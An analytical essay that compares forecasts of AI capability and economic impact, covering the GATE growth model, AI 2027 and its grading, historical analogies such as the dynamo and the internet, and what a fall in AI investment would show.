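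Besides METR's findings, Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. He was also struck by how fast AI had advanced in mathematics, where it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics reply that AI is good at proving things but has not shown it can ask deep questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because laboratories mostly want to know whether a new method works, which they can measure.

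In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that today's AI is still worse than people at almost everything and could not replace his video editor. But he expects AI research to produce systems that learn as flexibly as people do. A critic objected that somebody first has to define a good measure of progress. Patel suggested several, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. These may be good measures of general ability, but an AI that does well on them may still not know what a particular customer wants.

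He seems to have changed his forecast dates much more than his view of uses. In December 2025 he already thought that firms would quickly adopt AI once it was good enough, and he now expects such AI much sooner. If firms adopt it more slowly than he expects, his capability forecast could still be right, but the economic effects could come much later.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself rapidly with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence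 to expect this.

Erdil's forecast therefore does not rest only on slow diffusion. But in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of them argues that more horsepower alone did not cause the Industrial Revolution. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time, and he expects very smart AI likewise to be only one of many parts of a transition. Of these forecasts, this one is closest to the argument about uses, though neither of them says that improvement hardly matters.

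GATE contains an explicit link from capability to the economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides all work into a fixed list of tasks. As "effective compute" grows, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, AI can do more of them. Between the level C₀, where new automation begins, and the level T, where AI can do everything, the share of tasks it can do is

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

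Here f₀ is the share of tasks AI can already do. If f₀ is 10% and T is 10,000 times C₀, then raising effective compute to 100 times C₀ brings the share to 55%. An imaginary planner then uses AI for these tasks wherever it is worth the cost, without anyone having to discover a use, persuade a manager or change a law.

Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They also tried a version of the model in which investors doubted AI's potential, companies captured little of the benefit from their research, and workers could not change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation. This is useful evidence about those three obstacles, but it doesn't test the effect of slow diffusion. GATE also omits new kinds of task and inventions outside AI, either of which might raise growth, so some of its omissions may make its results too low.

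| Forecast | Date and probability | Assumption about uses |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | One use, AI research, is enough to reach these abilities |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI research first; other uses follow once AI can learn flexibly |
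| Erdil, in the debate with Kokotajlo | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | AI may be only one of many changes the economy needs |
| *GATE*, default settings | 23% growth in 2027, if the assumptions hold | AI does each task as soon as it can and the benefit exceeds the cost |

The dates are not directly comparable because Lifland et al. and Patel forecast AI's abilities, while GATE calculates growth. "Full automation" could also mean either that AI can do all work or that it actually does it.

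### Choosing a historical comparison

Forecasters often estimate the later steps from earlier technologies, but their estimates depend on which ones they choose. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb made work easier, but it stopped raising productivity once every workplace had one. If it raised output per hour by 10% over twenty years, it added about half a percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, because the dynamo led to a series of further inventions and the microscope improved research.

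All three are reasonable comparisons for some part of AI. A program that summarises meetings may resemble the light bulb, while an AI that designs experiments may resemble the microscope. In the paper's 2025 version, Baily and three colleagues placed generative AI with both the dynamo and the microscope, citing "substantial evidence". In the 2026 version, they called the evidence "suggestive". Even specialists find it hard to classify a young technology.

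The 2025 paper lists sixteen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. That is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. For example, the car needed the internal combustion engine, and the internet needed the computer. Only the last few spread through economies similar to today's, so a forecaster may have only three or four useful cases.

Three cases can establish little about how long the next technology will take. If we start with no idea how often major technologies take decades to pay off, and all three that we know of did, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. That is a good reason to expect a delay, but it leaves a 20% chance of a faster payoff, before considering whether AI differs from the other three.

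Like Rosenberg's anecdotes, the list contains only successes, so it has *survivorship bias*. The success rate would be 50% if 16 comparable technologies failed, and 10% if 144 did. Because the list doesn't show how many failed, it doesn't help estimate whether AI will transform the economy. It is more useful for estimating how long transformation takes if it happens, though even that estimate may be too short because the list omits technologies whose great use is still to come.

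Cryptocurrency has the opposite bias. Mullany's list from Gartner's graphs avoids both biases, but most of the technologies on it are much narrower. A better comparison class would contain every broad technology that met some test early in its life, such as a certain amount of investment or rate of improvement.

The Industrial Revolution is even harder to use as a comparison, because it happened only once. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The comparison may help readers imagine the size of the change, but it doesn't support the predicted timing, since the Industrial Revolution took most of a century to transform even Britain.

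### How two past forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* is a good test of trusting trends because it made many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared them with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The scenario overestimated the speed of progress, but it was much closer than a forecast that progress would stop.

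The average combines very different results. A discussion on Second Thoughts pointed out that it mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction. The measured benefit to people using AI in their work was only 17% of the prediction. AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction, and one of the graders replied that it had since risen above it. So use, measured by customer spending, kept up with predictions better than test scores did, while the benefit to workers lagged far behind. These results are a reason not to assume that effects follow automatically from either capability or sales.

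By November, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration in research due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is a different measure from the benefit to individual workers, so some of the earlier lag may remain.

The group's dates have moved by years in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its median date for automated coding about three to five years later, mostly because the forecasters had changed their model, not because of new evidence. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Shifts this large are almost as long as the five to ten years that Bresnahan's account implies for reorganising office work, so the capability step can add about as much uncertainty to a forecast as the later steps.

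Trusting a trend can also make a forecaster too cautious. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, algorithms improve by a factor of 243 at the actual rate, compared with less than 4 at the expected one.

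In 1998, the economist Paul Krugman dismissed the internet for lack of uses. He predicted in the magazine *Red Herring* that its growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other", and that by about 2005 it would be clear that its effect on the economy was no greater than the fax machine's.

He was badly wrong about use. The share of the world's people who were online rose from about 3% in 1998 to about 16% in 2005, and people then used social networks to say a great deal to each other. His forecast about the economy is harder to assess. Online shops made less than 3% of American retail sales in 2005, which on its own might have seemed to support him, but their share had reached about 16% by 2024. He judged the network by the uses he could imagine, and his deadline came before some of the largest uses had developed.

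These two cases can't show which habit is better in general. That would take a large set of dated forecasts collected before the outcomes were known.

### What a fall in AI investment would show

A collapse in AI investment would be evidence against some capability forecasts, but the strength of that evidence would depend on why investment fell. Some critics who expect a collapse make the stronger claim that it would prove the forecasts wrong.

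Investors put money into AI because they expect profit, which depends on prices, competition and interest rates as well as on what AI can do. If AI companies built excellent models but competed so hard that none could charge much for them, investors might lose a lot of money while users benefited, as happened with fibre-optic cables laid in the late 1990s.

Suppose we give a capability a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and we think a crash has a 20% chance of happening if progress is on course and a 50% chance if it has stalled. A crash should then lower our estimate from 60% to about 38%. But if we knew that higher interest rates had caused the crash, and would have done so whether or not progress had stalled, the crash would give us no reason to change our estimate.

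A crash could still slow later progress by reducing the supply of computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models improved by 0.55 points a year, with better methods accounting for about 0.30 of that. If computing power stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, two years' worth of gains would take about three years and eight months. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

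The effect would depend on who lost access to chips. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, though other companies might build it and rent it to them. If those builders ran out of money, the two companies could lose future capacity even if their customers were happy. If other users gave up their chips instead, OpenAI and Anthropic might get more computing power at a lower price.

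A crash could delay the automation of AI research that Kokotajlo forecasts. A crash after that automation might make little difference if AI could improve itself quickly using existing chips, which he thinks is more likely than not. GATE depends more directly on investment, because in that model growth funds more computing power, which automates more tasks and produces more growth.

Investment is already far below the optimum in GATE. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's best policy would have been to spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. They take this as some evidence that the world invests too little, and they doubt the common claim that AI is in a bubble. But they accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology, and investors may have noticed that their customers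 need time to adopt AI.

The capability forecasts can be tested more directly. If no company has anything close to a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, that will be strong evidence against Lifland and colleagues' forecast, even if investment is still growing rapidly.
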